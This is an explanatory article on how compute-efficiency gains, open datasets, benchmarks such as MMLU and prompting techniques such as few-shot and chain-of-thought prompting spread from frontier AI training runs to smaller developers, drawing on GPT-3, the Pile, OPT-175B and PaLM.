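# How benchmarks, datasets and prompting techniques spread from the largest AI training runs to the rest of the field

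## Why the largest training runs come first, and how others follow

In artificial intelligence, diffusion is the spread of capabilities, and of the models, data, code and methods behind them, from one developer to others. Much of what spreads begins in a few very large training runs. Almost no university or small company can afford a run of that size, so for a time one organisation has a model that can do things no other model can. Researchers elsewhere write tests based on its strengths and failures, collect its answers as data, and look for better ways to prompt it. Smaller developers then use those tests, datasets and prompting techniques to improve their own models.

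*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a series of case studies from the research group Rethink Priorities, lists trained models, datasets, algorithms and code among the things that spread. It describes several ways they spread, including open publication, replication, theft and leaks.

### The basic terms

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model predicts text well. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was probably the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Compute matters because model performance improves with it in a fairly regular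 way, which researchers describe with formulas called scaling laws. A large run also needs data, and engineers who can keep thousands of chips working together.

Most of the training data for a general language model is ordinary text and code, much of it from the web. Developers later add smaller collections, such as questions with worked answers, to teach the model particular skills.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. For example, ImageNet tests whether a program can identify what a photograph contains, and MMLU tests language models on exam questions from many subjects. A prompting technique is a way of writing the input so that the model does a task better, such as putting a few solved examples before the question. Adding examples doesn't change the model's weights, so anyone who can type text into the model can try it.

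How much an outsider can do with a model depends on the form of access. Many developers keep the weights on their own computers and let users send text and receive answers through an interface, usually an application programming interface (API). The developer can charge for this, watch for misuse and withdraw the service. Some interfaces also let customers partly retrain a version of the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023. Users can run such a model on their own machines, alter it and train it further, and the developer cannot take it back.

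### Cheaper training and the leader's advantage

Training a program to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the price fell by a factor of almost four every year. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) start from this fall in cost and ask who gains from it. The claim that small developers gain holds up better than the claim that large ones lose their advantage.

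Their model has two steps. A developer invests i dollars, and the hardware of the day converts the money into a budget of b operations:

b = f_h(i)

The algorithms of the day then convert those operations into performance p, provided that there is enough training data:

p = f_a(b)

Composing the two functions gives p = f_a(f_h(i)). Performance here means something directly measurable, such as how often a model mispredicts the next word. A capability is what that performance enables the model to do, such as write working code, and it may appear rather suddenly while performance improves smoothly.

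Over time, chips deliver more operations per dollar, and better algorithms get more out of each operation. The investment needed to reach a given level of performance therefore falls, so more developers can afford it. Pilz et al. call this the access effect. The performance achievable with a given investment also rises, which they call the performance effect. On a graph of performance against investment, both effects are the same shift of the curve, measured horizontally for access and vertically for performance. Any improvement that makes training cheaper for small developers therefore benefits large ones too.

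Heim and Pilz use an unnamed "Capability X" to illustrate how access to a capability spreads as compute efficiency improves. A model has X once its performance passes some threshold. At first, nobody can afford to train such a model. After one round of improvement, a large investor can. After a second, so can a secondary developer, such as a company that spends seriously on training but does not try to lead the field. After a third, so can an individual or an academic group, though by then the large investor has long since moved past X. Their plain-language summary, *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, calls the interval between the first developer's success and wide reproduction a "critical period", because governments have that time to prepare if X is dangerous.

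The two effects come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which describes them for data instead of money. Let f(d) be the performance a system reaches with d examples. A more efficient method performs as if it had more examples, so its performance is f(g(d)), with g(d) larger than d. It therefore needs fewer examples to match the old performance, and performs better with the same number. The paper tests the intuition that such methods would erode the position of data-rich companies, and finds it only partly right. If every company has the same algorithms, the ranking of companies does not change. The same technical gain may even be worth more to the leading company, because a 5% rise in user engagement earns more for a firm with many users.

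Exceptions can favour either the followers or the leader. Followers benefit when a task has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so further investment barely improves the leader's results while everyone else catches up. Most benchmarks also have a ceiling because no model can score above 100%, and two models with equal scores near the top may still differ greatly on harder work. Thresholds favour the leader. If a product is useless until its model passes a certain level, the first developer to pass it has the market to itself until the next round of improvement.

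The shorter version that Pilz and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2025 makes the same three simplifying assumptions: each developer's investment stays constant, everyone has equal access to efficiency improvements, and developers can use only the capabilities of models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that all three are false in practice. The assumptions introduce errors in different directions.

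### How long a follower waits

The model contains no numbers, and its graphs aren't meant to show how steep the curves are. A worked example helps, as long as readers treat its inputs as illustrative.

For hardware, this section follows Pilz and colleagues in estimating that operations per dollar double about every two years, or grow 1.41x a year. For algorithms, it uses an efficiency gain of 3x a year. That figure goes back to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which studied more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a set level of performance halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8x a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rounds this to 3x and gives the example of a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022 and would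 take only about 1,000 two years later.

Together the two inputs make training about 4.2x cheaper each year. If everyone must train their own models and budgets stay fixed, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget has to wait until training is ten times cheaper, which takes ln(10) / ln(4.24), or about 1.6 years (19 months). With a thousandth of the leader's budget, a hundred times less, the wait only triples to 4.8 years, because it grows with the logarithm of the budget gap.

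Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to reach the same performance for a tenth of the price. The example's inputs imply an eighteenfold fall over two years, which is the same order of magnitude, though a company's claim about its own product is weak evidence.

Budgets have also grown. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020. To add this growth to the example, we can use effective compute, which *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, defines as computation adjusted for algorithmic efficiency. If compute grows 5x a year and algorithms improve 3x, effective compute grows 15x a year. (The 5x counts operations, not dollars, so it already includes hardware improvements.) If the leader and follower both grow at that rate, a tenfold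 gap puts the follower about 10 months behind, or about 8 months if algorithms improve 6x a year.

| Budgets | Algorithms | Follower's share | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fixed | 3x a year | a tenth | 19 months |
| Both fixed | 3x a year | a thousandth | 4.8 years |
| Both developers' compute grows 5x a year | 3x a year | a tenth | 10 months |
| Both developers' compute grows 5x a year | 6x a year | a tenth | 8 months |
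| Only the leader's compute grows 5x a year; the follower's spending is fixed | 3x a year | a tenth at the start | 19 months at first, 30 months for what the leader reaches a year later |

The lags in the middle of the table are shorter because effective compute grows faster across the whole field, so a tenfold difference takes less time to cover. They don't mean that the follower is catching up, since it still has a tenth of the leader's effective compute every year.

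The follower also has to keep spending more to get those shorter lags. According to Epoch AI's trend page, the cost of frontier training is growing 3.5x a year, so a developer that spends $1 million on a run today would need to spend about $43 million in three years to stay a factor of ten behind. The last row of the table shows what happens to a developer that cannot spend that much. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the leaders' spending on compute is still rising, with Anthropic's growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Those figures cover more than training, but they make constant investment the least realistic of the three assumptions.

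The rate for algorithms is the least certain input. In the data of Ho and colleagues, the halving time could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months, which would put the fixed-budget lag for a tenfold gap between 14 and 29 months. Later estimates vary much more widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines the results of many tests into one scale of capability, directly estimated how much less compute newer models needed to reach a given level. Its estimates ranged from 2x to 400x a year, with a median around 10x, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable. The 6x in the table is simply a value between that median and the older 3x.

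Some of the disagreement is about what the rate measures. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), separates progress at the frontier from catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to match an existing model's capabilities. It forecasts catch-up progress of perhaps 20x over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x. At 20x, the follower with a tenth of a fixed budget would catch up after about 8 months instead of 19.

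Data may be one reason catching up is so much faster. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what researchers have called algorithmic progress may be improvement in the quality of training data. A follower can get good data from a leader's model by asking it questions and keeping the answers. If many followers have done this, estimates of catch-up progress already include some diffusion, and a lag calculated from them doesn't measure how far behind a developer working alone would be.

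The arithmetic above gives everyone the same 3x, but there is evidence that the smallest developers may gain less. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated the sources of the gains made from 2012 to 2023, which Ho and colleagues had estimated at a factor of 22,000. They took a small transformer, the network design behind most current language models, removed its modern components and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the components they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 10. They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design, at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy error target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run.

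By their estimate, a developer working at small scale saw efficiency improve less than 100-fold over the period. This is consistent with the formal model, which requires only that every budget buys more over time, not that every budget gains by the same factor. But if gains are larger at larger scale, a developer with a thousandth of the leader's budget waits longer than the 4.8 years in the worked example. How much longer is hard to say, because the estimate for the frontier runs of 2023 is extrapolated from experiments whose largest transformer had about 29 million parameters.

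### Three routes out of the laboratory, and one back

The remaining assumption, that developers have only the models they train themselves, is the one that matters most for benchmarks, datasets and prompting techniques. A follower who had to repeat every large run would lag by as much as the table shows. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier in cyber capabilities, and developers of open-weight models can draw on more than their own budgets. The products of a large run reach others by three routes.

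The laboratory may publish a paper that explains a method, a benchmark written to show off a new ability, a dataset, or the model's weights. This is the quickest route, but the laboratory decides whether to publish. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of that for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues thought at the time that efficiency improvements at the frontier spread mainly when employees changed companies. Some readers may also be unable to use a published method if it helps only in training runs that few can afford.

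Outsiders may instead make something new by using the laboratory's model, through its interface or from its weights. A student with a modest budget can find out which wording of a question gets the best answers. A university group can train a smaller model on the model's answers, which is called distillation, or keep only the exam questions that the best models get wrong. They don't need to know how the laboratory trained the model, and they pay only for queries or for machines to run the weights. The laboratory keeps some control over access through an interface, because it can set terms, block accounts or raise prices, but it has no such control over downloaded weights.

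Outsiders may also rebuild a model, dataset or benchmark once they know that it can be done. The laboratory shares only that news, sometimes with a score or a demonstration. The news is still useful, because a developer who knows that an approach works can put money into it without the risk that it leads nowhere. The worked example describes rebuilding a model, which depends more on falling training costs than the other routes do. Rebuilding a dataset or a benchmark can be much cheaper, since the main expense may be people's time.

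A single capability often spreads by more than one of these routes. A laboratory announces a result, outsiders with interface access find out what the model does well, and a third group uses their data to build an open version. It still helps to distinguish the routes, because they differ in who could have stopped the spread. A laboratory can decline to publish and can restrict its interface, but it cannot take back the knowledge that something works once other people have it.

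The largest developers also benefit from the work of smaller groups. When a university group publishes a prompting technique, benchmark or dataset, the largest laboratory can use it right away. It can train on the data, try to raise its score on the benchmark, or build the technique into its next model so that users no longer have to ask for it. This is the performance effect again, with outsiders supplying the improvement. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the most important gains grow with compute, some of what small groups invent will help the developer with the biggest cluster more than it helps the groups themselves.

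## GPT-3 and few-shot prompting, 2020 to 2022

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, put its training compute at about 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. The figure comes from a simple rule. For each token (a word or part of a word), the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much arithmetic again, which makes six operations per parameter per token. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens:

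6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.14 × 10^23

The largest version of Google's T5 had used about a tenth as much training compute as GPT-3. OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, on the same number of tokens, so the paper could show what changed with size. OpenAI published the method and results but did not release the weights, and outsiders could use the model only through an API.

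### How a few-shot prompt works

At the time, developers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of labelled examples. A few-shot prompt puts only a few solved examples before the question, and the model continues the text. Here is an invented prompt in the format that Brown and colleagues used for LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage:

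```
Maria put the kettle on and made a pot of ____. → tea
The referee checked his watch and blew his ____. → whistle
Tom had lost his key, so he climbed in through the ____. →
```

A good model will probably continue with "window". The solved lines show that the answer is a single word that finishes the sentence. Without them, the model might write a longer continuation that is grammatical but scores nothing. A prompt with an instruction and no examples is called zero-shot, and one with a single example is called one-shot. GPT-3's input could hold 2,048 tokens, typically enough for 10 to 100 examples.

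On LAMBADA, GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples and 86.4% with several. The same kind of prompt lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20 points. But when given examples, a version with 2.7 billion parameters beat Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion and held the previous record. The benefit also varied across three other tests, and each cell below gives the percentage of correct answers without examples, then with them.

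| Test | 125 million parameters | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT analogies | 35.6 → 30.5 | 52.7 → 53.5 | 53.7 → 65.2 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 1.8 → 5.5 | 8.2 → 33.5 | 14.4 → 41.5 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 4.2 → 7.0 | 41.8 → 57.5 | 64.3 → 71.2 |

On the analogies, only GPT-3, the largest model, gained much from the examples. On TriviaQA, the 13-billion-parameter model gained more than GPT-3, perhaps because GPT-3 already answered most of the questions without examples. Averaged across 42 benchmarks, few-shot scores rose faster with model size than zero-shot scores, though Brown and colleagues warn against treating the average as a rigorous measure.

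OpenAI had already tried few-shot prompting on GPT-2 in 2019, but GPT-2 scored only 4% on the Natural Questions test, where GPT-3 reached 29.9% with examples. GPT-3's results were evidence that the technique became useful at scale. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, GPT-3 needed fewer than eight examples per task to overtake BERT-Large, an older model fine-tuned on 125,000 examples. The best fine-tuned systems still scored much higher, at 89.0 to GPT-3's 71.8. Few-shot prompting could therefore produce a decent result on a new task with few examples, but often not the best result available.

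Brown and colleagues leave open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. In one test, they gave GPT-3 words with random symbols between the letters and asked for the original word. It got 8% right with no examples and 67% with examples. Such text is probably rare on the web, so recall can't easily explain the whole gain.

### A test built around the prompt

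Four months after the GPT-3 paper, a group based mainly at American universities turned few-shot prompting into a method of testing. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the benchmark now known as MMLU. Models had overtaken the human baseline on an earlier benchmark, GLUE, within a year of its release, and had nearly reached human level on its harder successor, SuperGLUE, in about the same time. MMLU was meant to be much broader. Students collected 15,908 multiple-choice questions by hand from free online sources, including practice papers for medical licensing and graduate entrance exams. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law.

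MMLU needs only five solved questions per subject, the same five for every model, whereas a benchmark that required fine-tuning would have needed a large training set for each subject. The prompt names the subject, shows up to five of these examples, then gives the test question and ends with "Answer:". The testing program compares the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D as the next token and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer.

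The university group tested four sizes of GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, so it did not need the model's weights. The three smaller ones, with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters, scored about 25%, no better than guessing. The largest scored 43.9% overall, ranging from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry. Crowd workers with no special training scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated, partly by educated guess, that experts would score about 89.8%. They also noted that models had begun to make meaningful progress on the test only in the previous few months, so large runs such as GPT-3's helped make the test worth building.

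UnifiedQA scored higher than GPT-3 in the paper, reaching 48.9% with only 11 billion parameters. Other researchers had fine-tuned it on existing question-answering datasets, which didn't include MMLU's own questions. A developer with a much smaller model could do better on this test by collecting suitable training data. This was an early sign of how followers would later close part of the gap.

Research groups also had to standardise their prompts before they could compare scores. EleutherAI, a research collective that began among volunteers online, wrote the Language Model Evaluation Harness, an open program that runs a model through many benchmarks with fixed prompts and scoring rules. (This differs from the kind of harness that gives a model tools and memory.) Small developers could then compare their models with others without writing the test code themselves. But in 2023 the company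 Hugging Face, which used the program for its public ranking of open models, found that different implementations of MMLU gave the same model quite different scores.

### An open substitute for the training data

OpenAI described GPT-3's training data but did not release it. According to Brown and colleagues, 60% of the training text came from a filtered version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Another 22% came from pages that web users had linked to, 16% from two collections of books identified only as Books1 and Books2, and 3% from Wikipedia (the shares are rounded). They sampled the sources they considered better more often, so training covered Wikipedia about 3.4 times but less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text. Outsiders could copy this mix but would have to collect the text themselves, and they could not tell which books were in the two collections.

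EleutherAI built an alternative and let anyone download it. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes 825 GiB of mostly English text from 22 sources, 14 of them new datasets. EleutherAI followed GPT-3's practice of repeating the better sources, which brings one full pass through the data to about 1,254 GiB. Web pages from Common Crawl make up 18% of that, compared with 60% of GPT-3's mix. Much of the rest is specialist material, such as scientific papers and computer code. *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022) cites the emails of the Enron company, chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system, and Books3, a large collection of books.

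To test the mix, EleutherAI trained models the size of GPT-2 on the Pile and compared them with models trained on raw Common Crawl and on CC-100, a cleaned version of Common Crawl. The Pile models did significantly better in many domains. EleutherAI then trained a series of open models on the dataset, including GPT-Neo, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX-20B. Larger developers used it too, and Meta included parts of the Pile in the training data for its copy of GPT-3.

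Data also cost much less than compute. Ben Cottier, who carried out the case studies in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, estimates that producing GPT-3's unprocessed dataset would have cost about $660,000. He estimates that the total compute for a model of this class cost about 31 times as much, with a 90% interval of 7 to 97 times.

### Seven months to a better model, 23 to an open one

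Cottier studied GPT-3 and eight other models. He calls a model "GPT-3-like" if it is a dense network (one that uses all its parameters for every token), predicts text, and took at least 10^23 FLOP to train. Seven of the nine qualify. The exceptions are GPT-NeoX-20B and PanGu-alpha, a Chinese model.

According to Gopher's documentation, DeepMind had the model, which was better than GPT-3, in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. A rich competitor could therefore catch up in seven months. Other researchers could not read about the result until DeepMind published it in December 2021, and DeepMind did not release the weights.

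Meta's OPT-175B, released in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3, was the first successful model explicitly intended to replicate it. Cottier counts nine earlier GPT-3-like models, including Google's PaLM and AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1-Jumbo, but none of their developers made the weights widely available. Meta gave OPT-175B's weights to researchers on request, and Cottier estimates that hundreds to thousands of people could qualify. BigScience, an international research collaboration, released BLOOM in the summer of 2022, and anyone could download it.

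The 23 months probably understate how long open models took to catch up, because benchmark scores can make a model look closer to the leader than it is. Cottier counted OPT-175B as equal to GPT-3 because its accuracy was about 2% lower on average over 14 benchmarks, which only just met his threshold. In November 2022 he was 90% confident that no model clearly better than GPT-3 was available for anyone to download immediately. In January 2023 he added a note that OPT-175B was very likely significantly less capable than GPT-3 overall, as was BLOOM.

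### What held the followers back

Cottier ranks access to compute as the main obstacle and expertise as the second. He puts the final training run of GPT-3 at $12 million, well above the $4.6 million that the previous section gave as a minimum. With failed attempts and preliminary experiments, the total comes to about $49 million. OPT-175B was much cheaper:

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
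| Compute for the final run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including experiments | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The ranges are Cottier's 90% intervals. The final run became about seven times cheaper in two years, partly because Meta used Nvidia's A100 chips, which can be up to six times as efficient for this work as the V100s OpenAI used. Meta had copied a 2020 design, so it did not get the full benefit of newer methods. In 2022 DeepMind published new scaling laws with its Chinchilla model, which showed that developers had made their models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Cottier estimates that following these laws would have cut the compute cost of a GPT-3 equivalent by another factor of three. Together, the two reductions would make it about 21 times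 cheaper, close to the eighteenfold fall over two years in the previous section's worked example, although better chips account for more of the fall here.

Money could make up for some missing expertise. To train a model like GPT-3 with a total compute budget of about $2 million, a developer would have needed the staff and hardware of one of the top three to seven laboratories, because it could hardly afford a failed run. Cottier thinks four people with two years of relevant experience between them could have managed with about $10 million. He is 85% confident that, in the first two years, every publicly known GPT-3-like model came from a company that worked on machine learning and had more than $10 million in capital, or from a collaboration that included such a company. The students who collected MMLU and the volunteers who assembled the Pile could not train a model like GPT-3 on their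 own.

Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers, but Cottier thinks they had not realised how useful such a model would be or how predictable the gains from scale were. He therefore ranks publicity about GPT-3 first among the things that sped up the models that followed it. Interest rose most when people began posting on Twitter what they had done with the API, not when the paper came out. His best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 brought forward the work at Google and DeepMind by six months, with an interval from 1 to 18 months. He could not separate the effect of the paper from that of the excitement or of inside knowledge, so the ranking rests largely on his judgement. Still, publicity could plausibly have sped up laboratories that could already afford the training run.

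Sponsored compute comes second, and it mattered most to groups with little money. The cloud company CoreWeave let EleutherAI use its machines for free to train GPT-NeoX-20B. In return, CoreWeave got a demanding test of its new hardware and learned what large training runs require. EleutherAI had set out to replicate GPT-3, but the finished model used about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, a sixth of GPT-3's compute, and performed significantly worse. Two French research agencies gave BigScience €3 million worth of support to train BLOOM on a public supercomputer. BLOOM was the only sponsored model of GPT-3's size, and it came two years after GPT-3.

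### How one release leads to the next

Open software for large training runs is third on Cottier's list. The history of this software is an example of what he calls a diffusion cascade, in which the spread of datasets, tools, smaller models and published methods helps others build a model that its developer has kept closed.

In 2019 Nvidia built Megatron, an 8-billion-parameter model based heavily on GPT-2, and published the code, called Megatron-LM. It later extended the code to train much larger models efficiently across many chips. OpenAI had not released the software it used for GPT-3, so Megatron-LM filled an important gap. Meta used it for OPT-175B, AI21 Labs for Jurassic-1-Jumbo, EleutherAI for GPT-NeoX-20B and BigScience for BLOOM. Sid Black, one of the main developers of GPT-NeoX-20B, told Cottier that Megatron-LM and a related Microsoft tool were frustrating to work with, but that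 he was glad to have them. Each new team still needed thousands of hours on expensive chips, but it could start without solving the same engineering problems again.

Cottier concludes that a laboratory that wants to slow the spread needs to keep more than the weights secret, since outsiders can learn a great deal from the methods and tools around a model. He estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine, and he thinks both delays probably slowed the followers significantly.

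### What was left by 2026

Few-shot prompting is still in use, but most chatbot users never need it. Developers now train models to follow instructions, so a user can usually describe a task without providing solved examples. Examples remain useful for showing a model the exact form an answer should take, and for testing a model before it has been trained to follow instructions. Few-shot prompting also led to chain-of-thought prompting, which the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes as few-shot prompting with the reasoning steps written into the examples.

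MMLU was useful for testing the strongest models for about four years. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and by 2024 the best models scored around 90%, which Hendrycks and colleagues had estimated as expert-level performance. Researchers who rechecked the questions in 2024 found errors in several percent of them, so a model's last few points may depend on matching wrong answers in the key. Researchers switched to harder versions of MMLU and new exams to compare frontier models. MMLU remains a convenient check for small models and early stages of training.

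The Pile included Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books, many of them still in copyright. The host of Books3 took it offline in 2023 after a complaint from a Danish group that represents rights holders, but copies had already spread. The Pile is small by current standards, since large developers now train on more than ten trillion tokens. In 2025 EleutherAI and its partners released a successor, the Common Pile, built from openly licensed and public-domain text.

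## Chain-of-thought prompting, from PaLM to reasoning models

Few-shot prompts worked poorly on problems that take several steps, such as arithmetic word problems. Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) named the technique and measured its effect in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They worked at Google, whose largest language model, PaLM, had 540 billion parameters and took about eight times as much compute to train as GPT-3.

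### One problem, prompted two ways

Here is an invented few-shot prompt with one solved problem:

```
A baker fills 3 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 20 rolls. How many rolls are left? → 16
A shelf holds 45 books. Readers borrow 18 and return 7. How many books are on the shelf? →
```

The solved line contains only a number, so the model will probably write a number straight away. The chain-of-thought version asks the same question but shows the working in the example:

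```
A baker fills 3 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 20 rolls. How many rolls are left? → Three trays of 12 rolls make 3 × 12 = 36 rolls. The baker sells 20, so 36 - 20 = 16 are left. The answer is 16.
A shelf holds 45 books. Readers borrow 18 and return 7. How many books are on the shelf? →
```

A capable model will now write out 45 - 18 = 27 and 27 + 7 = 34 before giving the answer, 34. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, which leaves little room for a long calculation if it answers directly. Once the model has written 27, that number is part of the text it works from, so the text can serve as a kind of working memory. *Inner Monologue*, a web page by Gwern Branwen, suggests that models didn't do this by default because they were trained to imitate ordinary text, in which people rarely show their working.

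Wei and colleagues used LaMDA, an earlier Google model with 137 billion parameters, to test other explanations for why written steps helped. It solved 6.5% of the problems in a mathematics test with ordinary examples and 14.3% with written steps. When they replaced the steps with a row of dots, it solved 6.4%, so extra tokens alone did not help. When they put the working after the answer, it solved 6.1%, so the model apparently had to write the steps first and then use them to reach the answer.

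### Large gains, but only from large training runs

The mathematics test was GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Most take two to eight steps to solve. Wei and colleagues wrote eight solved examples by hand and used them for every model. They tested five families of models, three of them Google's own, and used OpenAI's API to access the other two, GPT-3 and the programming model Codex. The table lists some of these models and the percentage of GSM8K problems each one solved.

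| Model | Parameters | Answers only | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| Codex | not disclosed | 19.7 | 63.1 |

The small models wrote steps that were fluent but illogical, and their scores fell. With only eight handwritten examples in its prompt, the largest PaLM more than tripled its score and narrowly passed the previous best of 55%. A version of GPT-3 had set that record after OpenAI fine-tuned it on a whole training set for the task and paired it with a second model to check its answers.

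Wei and colleagues put the threshold for benefiting from chain-of-thought prompting at around 100 billion parameters, but the 62-billion-parameter PaLM gained 20 points from it. Training that model took about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly as much as GPT-3, because Google trained it on more text. Training compute is probably a better guide than parameter count to whether the technique will help.

The benefit also depended on the task. On problems that needed only one operation, the largest PaLM scored 94.1% with or without the steps. On a test of everyday knowledge, it gained less than two points. Some small models did improve on easier arithmetic. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM, for example, rose from 26.2% to 30.5%.

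The choice of examples could matter a lot. When three of the researchers wrote separate prompts for a task about tracking coin flips, LaMDA scored 99.6% with one person's prompt and 71.4% with another's. Two researchers could not write a prompt that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote one that worked perfectly. A failed prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, and a technique like this benefits from many people trying it.

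### A sentence, a vote and a harder test

Three follow-ups appeared within the year. Several of the same Google researchers introduced self-consistency in March 2022. In this method, the model answers the same question many times with some randomness, and a program takes the most common answer. If five attempts at the library problem give 34, 34, 29, 34 and 52, the program picks 34. This helps because different correct solutions reach the same answer, while mistakes tend to produce different ones. With 40 attempts per question, all of which the user has to pay for, PaLM's score on GSM8K rose by about 18 points to 74%.

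In May 2022 Takeshi Kojima of the University of Tokyo and his colleagues replaced the examples with one sentence after the question, "Let's think step by step". This raised the GSM8K score of a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions from 10% to 41%. Handwritten examples could achieve higher scores, but the new prompt didn't require anyone to write examples for each task, and anyone with access to the API could try it immediately.

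BIG-Bench Hard followed in October. A group led by Google made it from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by researchers at many institutions, by selecting 23 tasks on which no earlier model had beaten the average human rater. With chain-of-thought prompts, PaLM beat the average rater on 10 of the 23 and Codex on 17. Many of the earlier failures had come partly from asking models for the answer before they had worked through the problem. Other developers then used BIG-Bench Hard as a standard test of reasoning until the best models came close to the maximum score, and in 2025 Google DeepMind replaced every task in it with a harder one. The best models also came close to the maximum on GSM8K, scoring over 95% by 2024.

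Citations give a rough measure of how far chain-of-thought prompting had spread. In *The Prompt Report*, Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues (2024) searched three databases and kept 1,565 papers about prompting, using GPT-4 for part of the sorting. They counted how often these papers cited one another, assuming that a paper about prompting is fairly likely to use or test the techniques it cites. Few-shot and chain-of-thought prompting were so prevalent that Schulhoff and colleagues treat them as the baseline for judging other techniques.

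Their catalogue has 58 text-based techniques, but researchers and companies commonly use only a few. Many are variations on having the model write out its steps. One has the model set out its reasoning as a table, another has it explore several possible next steps and drop the unpromising ones, and another has it write a program that a computer then runs. Citations don't prove that people use a technique, and papers about prompting are weak evidence of what ordinary users do. Still, the catalogue shows that a technique requiring no training can lead to a lot of research.

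### Access mattered more than ownership

The idea of having models write out their steps is older than the models that made chain-of-thought prompting work, though histories usually start with Google's paper. In 2017, researchers led by Wang Ling trained a model to solve algebra problems by writing out its reasoning in plain language. In 2021, OpenAI released GSM8K with worked solutions, written by crowd workers, for training models to do the same. That year, Maxwell Nye and colleagues at Google also fine-tuned models to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" before giving the final one.

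*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists the scale at which such methods began to help. For adding eight-digit numbers, a scratchpad helped models with as few as 40 million parameters, which took about 9 × 10^19 FLOP to train. That is over 3,000 times less than GPT-3, and well within a university's means. However, scratchpads required a separate round of training on suitable examples for each kind of problem. Chain-of-thought prompting required no extra training data, but it began to help only in models trained with around 10^23 FLOP.

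According to *Inner Monologue*, early users of OpenAI's API and of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, had found this out in July 2020. They noticed that the model failed at simple multiplication when asked directly, but could often manage it if the user set up a dialogue in which a character worked through the problem step by step. Branwen, who publicised the trick at the time, describes the academic versions as rediscoveries.

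A forum post by one of those early users, *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, shows the work involved. The author used AI Dungeon to get GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers. He or she first had the model describe the method, correcting it when it explained a step badly, then used one session to take the next number off the list and another to keep the running total. The process was slow, and the author nearly gave up several times. A reader who pasted in a similar opening question got a vague reply and asked whether there was a tutorial.

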